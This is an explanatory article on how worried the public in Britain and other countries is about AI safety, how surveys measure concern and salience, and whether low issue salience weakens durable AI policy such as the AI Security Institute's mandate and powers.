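# Public opinion on AI safety across countries, and whether low public concern weakens national AI governance

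## What is meant by public concern, salience and a lasting policy?

Public opinion on AI safety is what the people of a country think about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and what their government should do to limit them. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed the research for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, using a database of about 1,800 survey questions asked between 2014 and 2023. They found general support for regulation, mainly in North America and Europe, but only low to middling trust in companies or governments to manage AI well. A common fear is that politicians will drop or weaken their plans for AI despite this support, because voters who call AI dangerous rarely count it among the issues that matter most to them.

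AI safety policy means government action to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, through measures such as testing, incident reporting, licensing or limits on development. It mainly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, these models differ from conventional tools because they can serve many purposes. Some proposals also address superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

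The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government body that tests frontier AI models before and after release. It also advises ministers, but it does not regulate anyone. Ministers founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to its *About* statement.

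### Four measures that commentators run together

The claim that "the public is worried about AI" can be based on any of four measures. Prompted concern is the share of people who say they are worried about AI when a survey asks. Support for regulation is the share who favour a law or other rule. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, above all when they vote. Willingness to vote on the issue is a narrower measure, the share who would choose a different party or candidate because of AI. A person can be worried about AI and want a law without thinking about AI when they vote. They can express both views in a survey without weighing AI against other issues, but a single vote has to cover taxes, hospitals and everything else.

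| Measure | Usual way of asking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted concern | "How worried are you about AI?", or a statement to agree or disagree with | The question itself brings AI to mind |
| Support for regulation | "Do you support or oppose a law that would...?" | The question seldom attaches a cost |
| Salience | Choosing or ranking issues from a list, or an unprompted question about the country's most important problem | Lists inflate whatever is on them; unprompted answers mix importance with how bad things seem |
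| Willingness to vote on the issue | An exit poll, in which interviewers ask people leaving a polling station what decided their vote, or a question about a future vote | People are poor judges of their own reasons |

Two of these measures can give very different results in the same survey. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* gives the exact wording of an American survey from 2018, though opinion may have changed since then. About 84% of respondents agreed that AI "is a technology that requires careful management", and under 5% disagreed. Yet only about 28% thought that AI had at least a 60% chance of causing widespread harm within ten years. The figure for large cyberattacks was more than twice as high, and of the 15 global risks in the survey, only synthetic biology scored lower than AI. The agreement on careful management also means less than it seems to, because 82% of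 another group agreed with the same statement about robots, and someone who thinks companies should do the managing can agree without wanting a law.

### How the question makes the number

The format of a survey question can also bias the answers. *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, warns that less educated and less informed respondents tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. Researchers call this acquiescence bias. Asking respondents to choose between two opposed statements instead reduces it.

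Giving people a list of answers has a larger effect. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their vote. The economy was the choice of 58% of those given five issues to choose from, but only 35% of those who answered in their own words. Only 8% of the first group named something outside the list, while 43% of the second group did. An exit poll that leaves a minor issue such as AI off its list will therefore record almost nobody who voted on it, while a poll that includes it will pick up people who would never have thought of it themselves.

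An unprompted question, which lets people name issues or risks without a list, avoids that problem but has others. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* explains that more people skip such questions because typing an answer takes more effort than choosing one. An unprompted question also has to come first in the questionnaire, because respondents are much more likely to mention AI as a national problem if they have just answered ten questions about it.

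Small changes in a question's wording can turn a majority into a minority. In January 2003, 68% of Americans told Pew that they favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question mentioned that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. A poll question about an AI law resembles the first version if it leaves out the law's drawbacks. In *AI Public Opinion Polling*, Ready Research's collection of 1,785 poll questions from 50 countries, questions about concern over extinction from AI average 54% agreement, while questions about whether people perceive such a risk average 28%. Two groups of questions about general AI regulation, with nearly the same label, average 63% and 73%. The averages pool different countries and years, so wording cannot account for all of the differences, but quoting one figure alone would hide how much the results vary.

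People also have different things in mind when they hear "AI". In the 2018 survey, 63% said that virtual assistants such as Siri use AI, but only 36% said the same of Google Search. Worry about "AI" may therefore be about chatbots, lost jobs or driverless cars, and a government may not be addressing it by testing whether frontier models could help people make weapons.

Another worry is that many polls now use online panels of volunteers, who may not represent the public. The best available evidence is mildly reassuring. In late 2009, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, asked three American samples to name the country's most important problem: an internet panel recruited by visits to randomly selected homes, a telephone sample, and a volunteer online panel in which only 2% of those invited took part. The share naming the economy or unemployment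 was 49%, 54% and 51% respectively. Volunteer panels may be less reliable on AI, because people who answer online surveys for small rewards probably use AI more than other people do. Dreksler and colleagues found that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it, though more worried about certain risks.

Sponsors influence poll results mostly through the questions they choose. A campaign group and a technology company can each commission an honest poll and get a headline that helps its cause. In Ready Research's collection, all five questions about banning superintelligence come from one organisation and one country. Their average of 63% support could still be accurate, but the collection has no other organisation's result to compare it with.

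### Importance and how bad things seem

Salience is the hardest of the four to measure. Since the 1930s the standard tool has been an unprompted question from the pollster George Gallup: what is the most important problem facing the country today? Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, a working paper that became the journal article *On the salience of political issues* (2005), argued that the answers confuse two things. One is importance, meaning the weight that a voter gives an issue when judging politicians. The other is the degree to which the issue is a problem, meaning the distance between what the voter wants and what the voter is getting. In symbols, for each issue:

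IP = b × |S − Q|

Here b is the weight (a voter's weights across all issues add up to 1), S is what the voter wants, Q is the existing policy or state of affairs, and IP is how far the issue counts as an "important problem". The voter names the issue with the highest IP. In Wlezien's invented example, an issue with importance 0.9 and problem 0.1 scores 0.09, and so does an issue with importance 0.1 and problem 0.9. An issue that a voter cares about intensely but is fairly content with therefore scores the same as one that hardly matters to the voter but leaves them very dissatisfied.

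Wlezien checked how much this matters in practice, using Gallup answers from 1973 to 2000. Rough indicators of the state of the American economy and public dislike of Russia accounted for about 73% of the variation over time in mentions of the economy and just under 60% for foreign affairs. Any changes in importance had to fall within the remaining variation, which also included sampling error. When the economy weakened, fewer people named foreign affairs, even if nothing had happened abroad. The exact percentages are unreliable because the series has only 28 yearly points and dislike of Russia is a crude measure of threat. Still, it is hard to dispute that mentions depend on how bad a problem seems as well as how important people think the issue is. If few people name AI, they may not care about it, they may care but see no problem yet, or they may be naming rising prices instead.

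The Gallup wording also puts AI at a disadvantage because it covers only one country and the present day. Yeager and colleagues tested the effect of this wording with global warming. When the question was about the most important problem facing the country today, 1% named global warming or the environment. When it was instead about which future problem would be most serious for the whole world if nobody acted against it, 25% did, more than named any other problem. Mentions of the economy fell from 49% to 10%. The telephone and volunteer samples showed a similar jump in mentions of global warming or the environment. Many of the harms people fear from frontier AI are also global and still to come, so the standard question will tend to miss them. But elections are about the country today, so the narrower wording may be more relevant for predicting votes.

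Researchers have had little success finding a better measure of salience. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) compared British answers about the most important "issue" with answers about the most important "problem" and found them very similar. *Measuring issue salience in British elections* (Johns, 2010) found that in 2005 people with little relevant knowledge often named issues that were prominent in the campaign. This suggests that they were reporting the national agenda rather than their own priorities. Asking people directly how important an issue is has not solved the problem either. *New Measures of Issue Salience* (Niemi and Bartels, 1985) examined importance questions from American election studies of 1979 and 1980 and found no sign that voters gave more weight to the issues they had called important. According to Good Authority,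 a site where political scientists explain research, no method is generally accepted.

### Which number a politician has reason to act on

In a hypothetical constituency of 100 voters, 75 tell pollsters they are worried about AI and 65 say they want a law to control it. Three would switch their vote over the issue, and all three are among the 65.

A politician who cares only about keeping the seat has reason to respond to the three supporters whose votes depend on the law. The other 62 will vote the same way whether or not the politician passes it. Whether the three matter depends on the margin. If the politician leads a single rival by 51 to 49 and all three defect to the rival, the politician loses by 48 to 52. If the lead is 60 to 40, the politician still wins by 57 to 43. The politician also has to count the voters the law would drive away, since winning over three and losing three others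 has no net effect.

The 65 still matter because they make it politically safer for a politician who already wants the law to support it, and because an accident or a rival's campaign could turn more of them into switchers. Polls can't predict how many of the 62 would switch, so a cautious politician may act well before the number of switchers rises from three to ten.

### What counts as a lasting policy

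Political scientists distinguish between congruence, responsiveness and durability. A policy is congruent with public opinion if it matches what the majority wants at a given time. In the invented constituency, an AI law would be congruent even if ministers had passed it for reasons unrelated to public opinion. Responsiveness means that a change in public opinion causes a later change in policy, which is much harder to prove than congruence. A policy is durable if it keeps its powers, budget and purpose after leaders, governments or priorities change.

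Outsiders can observe how durable a policy is. They can check whether it rests on a statute, which takes a vote in parliament to repeal, or on a decision that the next minister can reverse. They can also check whether the budget has been maintained, what the responsible body can compel companies to do, whether its mandate has changed, and whether it still exists after the government that created it has left office.

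AISI shows why all of these need checking. A Conservative science secretary launched it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, and it has survived under Labour with a substantial budget, but its mandate has shifted. In a statement published by UK Parliament, the government said AISI focuses on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and placed bias and freedom of speech outside its central work. Its powers are also weak. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, AISI depends on voluntary cooperation because no legislative framework for frontier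 AI exists.

That dependence affects which models AISI can test. In September 2026 AISI disclosed that the American company Anthropic had allowed no organisation outside the United States to use its Mythos 5.1 model. A month later, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list them all. An institution can keep its staff and building while gaining and losing access to the models it exists to test. Its survival alone is therefore weak evidence that a policy is durable, and a policy can also be diluted if the institution never receives the powers it was meant to have.

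### The claim and its rivals

The claim that public indifference weakens AI safety policy has four steps: people have little concern about AI, so it has low salience when they vote, so a politician who retreats on AI safety faces no electoral penalty, and so the policy is diluted or abandoned. Each step can fail separately. Salience might be low even where concern is high, in which case the argument starts at the second step. The last step also requires someone who wants a weaker policy, such as a company, a finance ministry or a foreign government, because the absence of a penalty is not a reason to weaken it.

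On a rival account, expert bodies can last, and even steer governments, without public attention. This account draws on the idea of quiet politics, which is policy-making on issues that few voters follow, where organised interests and officials have most influence. Low public attention usually favours industry, but officials may be the ones pressing for safety. Late in 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that AISI had briefed him by letter on the growing risks, and that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* said that AI had been largely peripheral for him when he took office in July. One credited his change of mind to AISI's letter and a cyberattack on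 the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. The attack was a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that draws public and political attention to a problem. The episode fits the expert account quite well, but it does not separate the influence of experts from that of public opinion. Another commentator thought that Downing Street felt a need to show it had a grip on the issue, which sounds like concern about voters. The episode is also limited evidence of a lasting policy, because a cabinet committee is easier to undo than a statute.

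Others reject the chain's starting point. They argue that the public is already worried enough, and that lobbying, the hope of economic growth, rivalry between states or dependence on foreign technology blocks policy, so more concern would change little. The Indian Express cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. If those reports are right, British voters could not have removed that obstacle.

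Causation may also run the other way, because governments shape opinion as much as they follow it. After the attack on the benefits department, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account. Such advice could well raise prompted concern in the next survey. A researcher who compared that result with a tougher policy a few months later would find what looked like policy responding to opinion, although ministers had acted first. A government that talks mainly about growth could lower concern in the same way and then cite the polls as a reason to do nothing.

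## How worried are people in Britain about AI?

About three-quarters of adults in Britain tell pollsters they are concerned that AI could threaten humanity. When asked to name important issues facing the country, without a list to choose from, about 2% mention AI or technology. Pollsters collected these answers within six weeks of each other, in December 2025 and January 2026. Many people in Britain are therefore worried about AI, but few think of it as a national issue.

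### AI as a cause of human extinction

Since 2016, the polling company YouGov (2023) has repeatedly asked people in Britain to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% by mid-2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 polls, ChatGPT became widely known, and senior figures in the field signed a statement that ranked the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. AI was the only item on the list whose share rose over those 15 months, though it remained far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

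The jump is less dramatic than it looks, because although more people saw AI as a possible cause of extinction, the share who thought an extinction event likely in their own lifetime stayed at about one in ten. When YouGov asked in 2023 what people associated with AI, only 17% thought first of its apocalyptic potential, while 52% thought first of everyday effects such as those on jobs. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* gave almost the same figures, 18% and 50%, in November 2023, after months of warnings about AI and in the week that Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit.

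For *British public perception of existential risks* (2024), the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It gave them no list to choose from, because a list can suggest answers. The survey ran from 31 July to 2 August 2024. Rethink Priorities recruited respondents online through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. About 9% named AI, close to the share who named natural disasters (10%) but well below the shares who named asteroids and other cosmic events (25%), pandemics (37%), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and climate change (58%).

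The gap between 17% and 9% probably does not mean that fear of AI halved in a year. Rethink Priorities pointed out that nearly all its respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have chosen about two each. That should have pushed every figure up, and the figure for climate change did rise, from 38% to 58%, but the figure for AI fell. Rethink Priorities offered two tentative explanations. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but not say so for fear of looking silly. If the second is right, some concern is hidden and could surface quickly once respectable people start to voice it.

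Neither survey measures how worried people are, because both require respondents to write down three causes of human extinction. A respondent who considers extinction almost impossible may still list AI third, while one who is frightened of AI will leave it out if nuclear war, climate change and pandemics frighten them more.

### What people say when pollsters ask about AI

Questions that name AI produce much higher figures. On 4 December 2025 YouGov polled 1,287 UK adults online and found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, while 20% were not very concerned or not concerned at all. The 75% includes 29% who were very concerned and 45% who were somewhat concerned (the parts do not add up because of rounding). The question was only about whether AI "could eventually" pose a threat, so a person can be somewhat concerned while thinking the threat unlikely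 and far away. The 29% figure is probably a better guide to how many people hold the view strongly.

In other surveys, people are at least as worried about their livelihoods. King's College London (2026) commissioned the polling firm Opinium to survey 2,000 people aged 16 and over across the UK from 16 to 22 April 2026. Of these, 41% were afraid of AI and 48% would rather avoid it. Only 24% thought AI was positive for humanity, and 39% disagreed. Opinion was less divided on the economy. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten were worried about the economic effects, six in ten thought AI would destroy more jobs than it creates, and half expected its impact to be worse than a normal recession. One in five thought it would cause civil unrest.

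Other worries are more mundane. DSIT, the government department that houses AISI, surveyed the public between November 2025 and March 2026 for its public engagement survey, and 74% of respondents were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate. That is almost the same as YouGov's figure for a threat to humanity, but a chatbot getting a train time wrong is a very different problem. A minister told only that three-quarters of the public are worried about AI could respond with accuracy labels on chatbots or compulsory tests of frontier models, and claim public backing for either.

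The best evidence on change over time comes from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). ONS (2026) surveyed 3,510 people in Great Britain between 3 and 28 June 2026, sampled at random from people who had answered earlier official surveys. It found that 38% thought AI had more risks than benefits, 13% thought the reverse, and 43% thought the two were equal. The 38% is up from 26% in November 2023 and 25% in August 2024. The ONS slightly changed the definition of AI it showed respondents over this period, for instance by adding self-driving vehicles to the examples, but such small edits are unlikely to explain a rise of 13 percentage points.

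Most of the people who have become sceptical about AI seem to have had no opinion before. The share who disagreed that AI would benefit them personally almost doubled, from 14% in November 2023 to 27% in June 2026. Over the same period, the share who neither agreed nor disagreed fell from 47% to 37%, while agreement barely moved, from 38% to 36%. The ONS did not follow the same individuals, however, so some enthusiasts may have turned against AI while others replaced them.

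A second survey series also shows concern rising, but more slowly. Tothemaonline's *4 στους 10 γυρίζουν την πλάτη στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report, covers a study by King's College London's Digital Futures Institute and the research programme Responsible AI UK. In that study, the share of UK adults who saw more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who saw more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. These figures leave only 14% for all other answers, whereas 43% of ONS respondents called risks and benefits equal. That difference alone could explain why the June figure is 38% in the ONS series and 52% in the King's series. It also makes the size of the increase uncertain, because people who move from "equal" to "more risks" raise the ONS figure but may have been counted as worried all along in the King's study.

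The ONS also asked how AI might harm people's own lives. The most common answers were that it makes fake news harder to spot (81%), that someone may use their personal data without consent (77%) and that it makes cybercrime more likely (63%). Only 7% thought AI could not affect them negatively. Cybercrime overlaps with AISI's work, but fake news and personal data mostly do not. A government could therefore do a lot about frontier AI without addressing the most common worries.

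### What people say when nobody mentions AI

Ipsos, another polling company, telephones about a thousand adults each month and asks, "What would you say is the most important issue facing Britain today?" It then asks what other important issues they see, and sorts the answers into categories. In Ipsos' *Issues Index January 2026* (2026), based on 1,004 interviews between 7 and 13 January, 2% mentioned AI or technology in answer to either question, compared with 41% for immigration, 34% for the economy and 24% for the health service. Fewer than 0.5% called AI or technology the most important issue.

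Two per cent of that sample is about 20 people, and sampling error is roughly one percentage point either way. Some of the 20 may not have meant AI, because Ipsos counts AI and technology together. There was no real change between January and August in the share naming AI or technology as the most important issue. Ipsos' *Issues Index August 2026* (2026) reports 1%, which looks like an increase, but this is five people out of 995, or 0.5% before rounding. In the same survey, 40 people said they did not know what the most important issue was.

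It would be easy to conclude that the British dismiss the dangers of AI. A comparison with other catastrophic risks suggests otherwise.

| Risk | Chosen from a list as a likely cause of extinction (YouGov, 2023) | Mentioned without a list as an important issue facing Britain (Ipsos, January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 55% | 1% |
| Climate change (Ipsos adds pollution and the environment) | 38% | 7% |
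| Pandemics | 29% | Under 0.5% |
| AI (Ipsos adds technology) | 17% | 2% |

The surveys are more than two years apart, but the gaps are too large for that to matter much. More than half of the public considered nuclear war a likely cause of extinction, yet hardly anyone mentions it when Ipsos asks about the important issues facing Britain today. People mention AI slightly more often than nuclear weapons. They seem to take the question to be about current conditions, as Yeager and colleagues' experiment with global warming would suggest. AI's score of 2% is therefore poor evidence that people think AI is safe, though it is better evidence about what voters will have in mind at an election.

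The ONS asks a similar question but lets respondents select as many issues as they like from a list. In the ONS (2026) bulletin, which covers 3,520 respondents from 7 October to 1 November 2026, the top issues were the cost of living (90%), the health service (79%) and the economy (71%). The bulletin gives figures for ten issues, down to industrial action at 10%, but not for AI. The ONS publishes the remaining answer options in a separate dataset. The missing figure does not show that concern about AI is zero, since respondents cannot select an issue that is not on the list.

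If the ONS added AI to its list, many respondents would probably select it. In June 2026, 53% of ONS respondents selected climate change and the environment, while only 7% of Ipsos respondents had brought up the environment, including climate change, in January. Different samples and methods explain part of that gap, but most of it must come from the ONS giving respondents a list. A campaigner could therefore turn AI from an issue that 2% mention into one that a third or more select by persuading the ONS to list it, without changing any voter's mind.

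Some people who worry about AI may record it in surveys as a worry about employment. The share of ONS respondents who called employment an important issue rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026, and was 51% in the autumn. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that 57% of the public in the King's College London survey thought AI would lead to widespread unemployment. Someone who fears losing an office job to AI may well tick "employment", but so may someone whose local factory has closed, and the ONS figures do not separate them. If AI becomes an election issue in Britain, the debate may be about jobs, which would do little to advance the testing of frontier models.

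### What the warnings of 2026 changed

The British public heard several alarming claims about AI in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and King Charles spoke of "existential dangers" if the technology fell into the wrong hands. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in a week of such warnings. Ipsos (2026) reported record anxiety about technology in Britain the same month, in a preview of the tenth edition of its Global Trends survey. Worry was already increasing before September, as the ONS had recorded growing doubts by June.

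On 10 September, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence ending all human life* (2026) asked the public whether this was a realistic or an unrealistic prospect. A person who accepts Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance could honestly choose either answer, because 10% is unlikely but not fanciful. The question also does not measure how much the prospect worries people. It is closer to the extinction surveys of 2023 and 2024 than to the December 2025 question about concern, so the answers cannot show whether the 75% has grown.

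Opinium carried out the most detailed poll from this period for the radio station LBC, which published it the day after Burnham addressed the UN in New York. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that 69% of UK adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less. In the same poll, 37% said that developers should pause work on the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards are in place, and 18% said that they should stop altogether. If respondents could choose only one of these answers, as seems likely, 55% wanted at least a pause. Wanting a pause is a stronger position than supporting rules in general, but Opinium did not ask respondents to weigh it against drawbacks such as slower growth or a lead for China.

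Almost one in four also said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, though most of them had only cut back. Priya Minhas of Opinium took this as a sign that the wider debate was reaching people and changing their behaviour as well as their attitudes. She may be right, but the poll is weak evidence for a change. LBC's article gives no sample size, fieldwork dates or earlier results for the same questions. People also often misjudge their own reasons, and mentioning the warnings in the question prompts them to give that reason.

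Some of the people who told Opinium that the September warnings had made them cut back on AI may have already done so before the warnings. In a June study covered by Tothemaonline, 42% of respondents were already deliberately limiting their use of AI. The most common reason, given by 29%, was privacy, security and compliance with rules, while 22% preferred to keep working in the way they knew.

By October, Britons' concerns about AI looked more ordinary. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons used AI every week and that their concerns centred on privacy and trust. This suggests that few of those who cut back were giving up AI for good. It does not rule out lasting fear of a catastrophe, because people can use a chatbot and still think its successors will be dangerous.

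A lasting effect on salience would matter most to politicians, and the monthly Ipsos figures offer a rough check. Ipsos' *Immigration still seen as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026), published on 29 September, put defence and foreign affairs fifth with 16%. Ipsos' *Inflation concern rises to join immigration as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026), published on 20 November, put the health service fifth with 17%. AI was not in the top five in either month. It could still have risen from 2% in January to 8% or even 10%, which would be a remarkable increase but not enough to reach the top five.

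The share of people who mentioned inflation also rose, from 21% in August to 27% in September and 37% in November, its highest level since August 2023. In Wlezien's terms, inflation had become a bigger problem, which could have reduced mentions of AI even if people cared about AI as much as before. The warnings about AI may therefore have affected voters' thinking more than the rankings show. But AI still has to compete with inflation for the attention of politicians facing an election.

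YouGov could test most clearly whether the rise in concern has lasted by repeating its December 2025 question in the same words. If the share who are very concerned has risen from 29% to 40%, the warnings probably had a lasting effect. A share close to 29% would suggest that the warnings frightened people for only a few weeks, or mainly reached people who were already worried.

### Who worries more

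Women are more negative about AI than men in most of the surveys. In June 2026, 42% of women and 34% of men told the ONS that AI had more risks than benefits. ITPro reports that in the King's College London survey, 44% of women disagreed that AI is positive for humanity and 18% agreed. Yet men were just as likely as women to report each of the harms the ONS asked about. Women seem to be more negative because they expect fewer benefits. Only 31% of women thought AI would benefit them, compared with 41% of men, and 4% of women thought it could raise their income, compared with 10% of men.

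The ONS found no difference between age groups in the share who saw more risks than benefits in AI, although pensioners are often pictured as more anxious about it than young people. Older people expect less from AI. Only 16% of those aged 70 and over thought it would benefit them, compared with 47% of those under 30. But they also have less to lose from it at work. Nearly half of adults under 50 thought AI could put their job at risk, against 4% of those aged 70 and over, and the oldest group was the most likely to say that AI could not harm them (14%). The June study that Tothemaonline covered found that Generation Z used AI more often than millennials or baby boomers and was also more likely to see more risks than benefits. After the September warnings, about a third of people aged 18 to 34 told Opinium that they had cut back on using AI or stopped, compared with almost a quarter of all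 adults.

The widest gap is between people who use AI and people who don't. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that 59% of Britons had an unfavourable view of AI companies, compared with 34% of daily AI users and 76% of non-users. Using AI may make people more favourable, in which case concern should fade as use spreads. But people who distrust AI companies may also avoid their products, which would produce the same gap. The trend since 2023 offers little support for the first explanation, because AI has spread widely while the share of people who see more risks than benefits has risen. Dislike of the companies is also a poor measure of fear of the technology, since a person can resent a company for how it treats artists and have no opinion about whether AI could cause human extinction.

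Party support makes little difference to overall attitudes to AI. Hale reports that opinions of AI companies hardly varied with it. Political values matter more to views on particular uses. The 42nd British Social Attitudes report (NatCen, 2025) found that people with right-wing views were more likely to think the benefits of AI outweighed their concerns across a range of uses. People with authoritarian views were more positive than libertarians about facial recognition in policing and about using AI to decide who is eligible for welfare. People with left-wing or libertarian views cared more about whether AI tools were fair and accurate. These disagreements are largely about how far the state and employers should use AI on people, and may not extend to the dangers of frontier models.

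In the 2024 survey, Reform UK voters tended to be the most likely to name AI as a cause of extinction. This is the only political pattern in views on extinction, and it is unexpected because Reform is a right-wing party whose manifesto had not raised concerns about AI. Rethink Priorities advised caution and suggested that the question format might explain the pattern, since Reform voters were much less likely to name climate change, which left many of them with a free slot for another cause. The 9% of the sample who named AI also amounts to only about 130 people, so there are very few from each party.

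## How does concern about AI differ between countries?

In most international surveys, people in Britain worry about AI more than average but less than Americans do. People in China, Vietnam and Singapore are far more hopeful. The ranking of other countries is less settled because it changes with the question. Italy, for example, ties for first in worry in one survey and comes close to last in another. Most of these surveys ask about AI in daily life or in society generally, so they are weak evidence about fear of losing control of AI.

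### Where Britain stands

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports one of the most careful comparisons, a survey by Pew Research Center. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April 2025, by telephone in 13 countries, face to face in ten and through a randomly recruited panel in Australia. It added 5,023 Americans in June. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. In Britain 39% were mainly concerned, compared with 34% in the median country. The share was higher than in Britain in six countries: the United States and Italy (50% each), Australia (49%), Brazil (48%), Greece (47%) and Canada (45%). It was lowest in South Korea, at 16%.

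Britain stands out more in the 2026 edition of the Ipsos AI Monitor, which covers 32 countries. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of Britons said products and services using AI made them nervous, against an average of 50%, and only 29% said they were excited by them. Ipsos asks about nervousness and excitement separately, so a person can report both. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that 53% were nervous and 52% excited in an earlier edition with 30 countries, so some people must have been both. Pew's figures for worry are lower partly because it makes respondents weigh the two feelings against each other.

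Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a survey published in June 2026. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between states. In Britain, only 2% had mentioned AI or technology to Ipsos in January as an important issue facing the country. The two results are compatible because Public First asked about the future and seems to have given people a list, both of which push AI up the ranking. Its survey therefore doesn't show that AI now matters more than immigration to how people vote.

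Public First also asked whether AI would make society better or worse. On balance, answers were most negative in the United States and Canada, followed by France, Britain and Germany. They were most positive in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

The research firm GlobeScan surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 countries and territories in July and August 2025. It asked how serious they considered several possible global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence". GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* gives country figures only for Generation Z, the youngest adults. The share of them who called the dangers very serious ranged from 12% in Japan and Thailand to 40% in India and the United States, with a median of 27%. In Britain it was 30%.

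The most hopeful results come from a Gallup poll, carried out with Microsoft, of at least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern overall but that people in Western countries are very worried. On average, 72% felt curious, happy or excited about AI and 41% felt worried, sad or angry, according to *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* (Cave, The New York Times). Britain was one of seven rich Western countries that dominated the list of the most concerned. Microsoft sells AI products, and counting curiosity as optimism is generous, since people can be curious about something that frightens them.

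Only one of the main surveys includes a direct question about whether AI could destroy humanity. Public First conducted it for the news organisation Politico in September 2026, and topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026) gives the results in Greek.

| Survey | What it measured | Britain | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poushter and colleagues: Pew, 25 countries, 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 39% | Median 34%; US and Italy 50%, South Korea 16% |
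| Ipsos: AI Monitor, 32 countries, 2026 | AI products and services make them nervous | 62% | Average 50% |
| GZERO Media: Public First, 15 countries, June 2026 | Whether AI will make society better or worse | Fourth most negative | US and Canada most negative, Nigeria most positive |
| GlobeScan: 33 countries and territories, 2025, Generation Z only | Dangers of AI are a "very serious" global problem | 30% | Median 27%; US and India 40%, Japan and Thailand 12% |
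| Cave: Gallup, 37 countries, 2026 | Feelings about AI and its expected effects | Among the most concerned | US most concerned; over 90% in China and Vietnam expect better daily life |
| topontiki.gr: Public First for Politico, six countries, September 2026 | At least a "moderate" risk that AI destroys humanity | Almost two-thirds | Over half in every country |

### The ranking changes with the question

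The United States has the most consistent result, ranking at or near the top for worry in the Pew, GlobeScan, Gallup and June Public First surveys. Few other countries rank similarly from one survey to the next. Half of Italians told Pew they were mainly concerned, but only 13% of young Italians told GlobeScan that the dangers were very serious. India's figure was 19% in the Pew survey, the second lowest, but 40% in GlobeScan's, tied for the highest. Across the 22 countries included in both surveys, the correlation between the Pew and GlobeScan figures is almost exactly zero.

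Age accounts for some of this. Older adults were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned in 18 of Pew's 25 countries, so a sample of young people should be less concerned. That could help explain Italy but not India, where GlobeScan's young respondents look more worried than Pew's adults. Question wording matters too. Someone who is thrilled by AI can still call its dangers very serious, and would count as worried in GlobeScan's survey but not in Pew's.

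The two surveys also sampled different groups of Indians. Poushter and colleagues found that fewer than half of adults in India had heard even a little about AI, and about a quarter gave no answer to the question about concern and excitement. Pew's 19% is therefore low partly because many people had no opinion. GlobeScan's respondents in India were all online, so they were probably more likely to have heard of AI.

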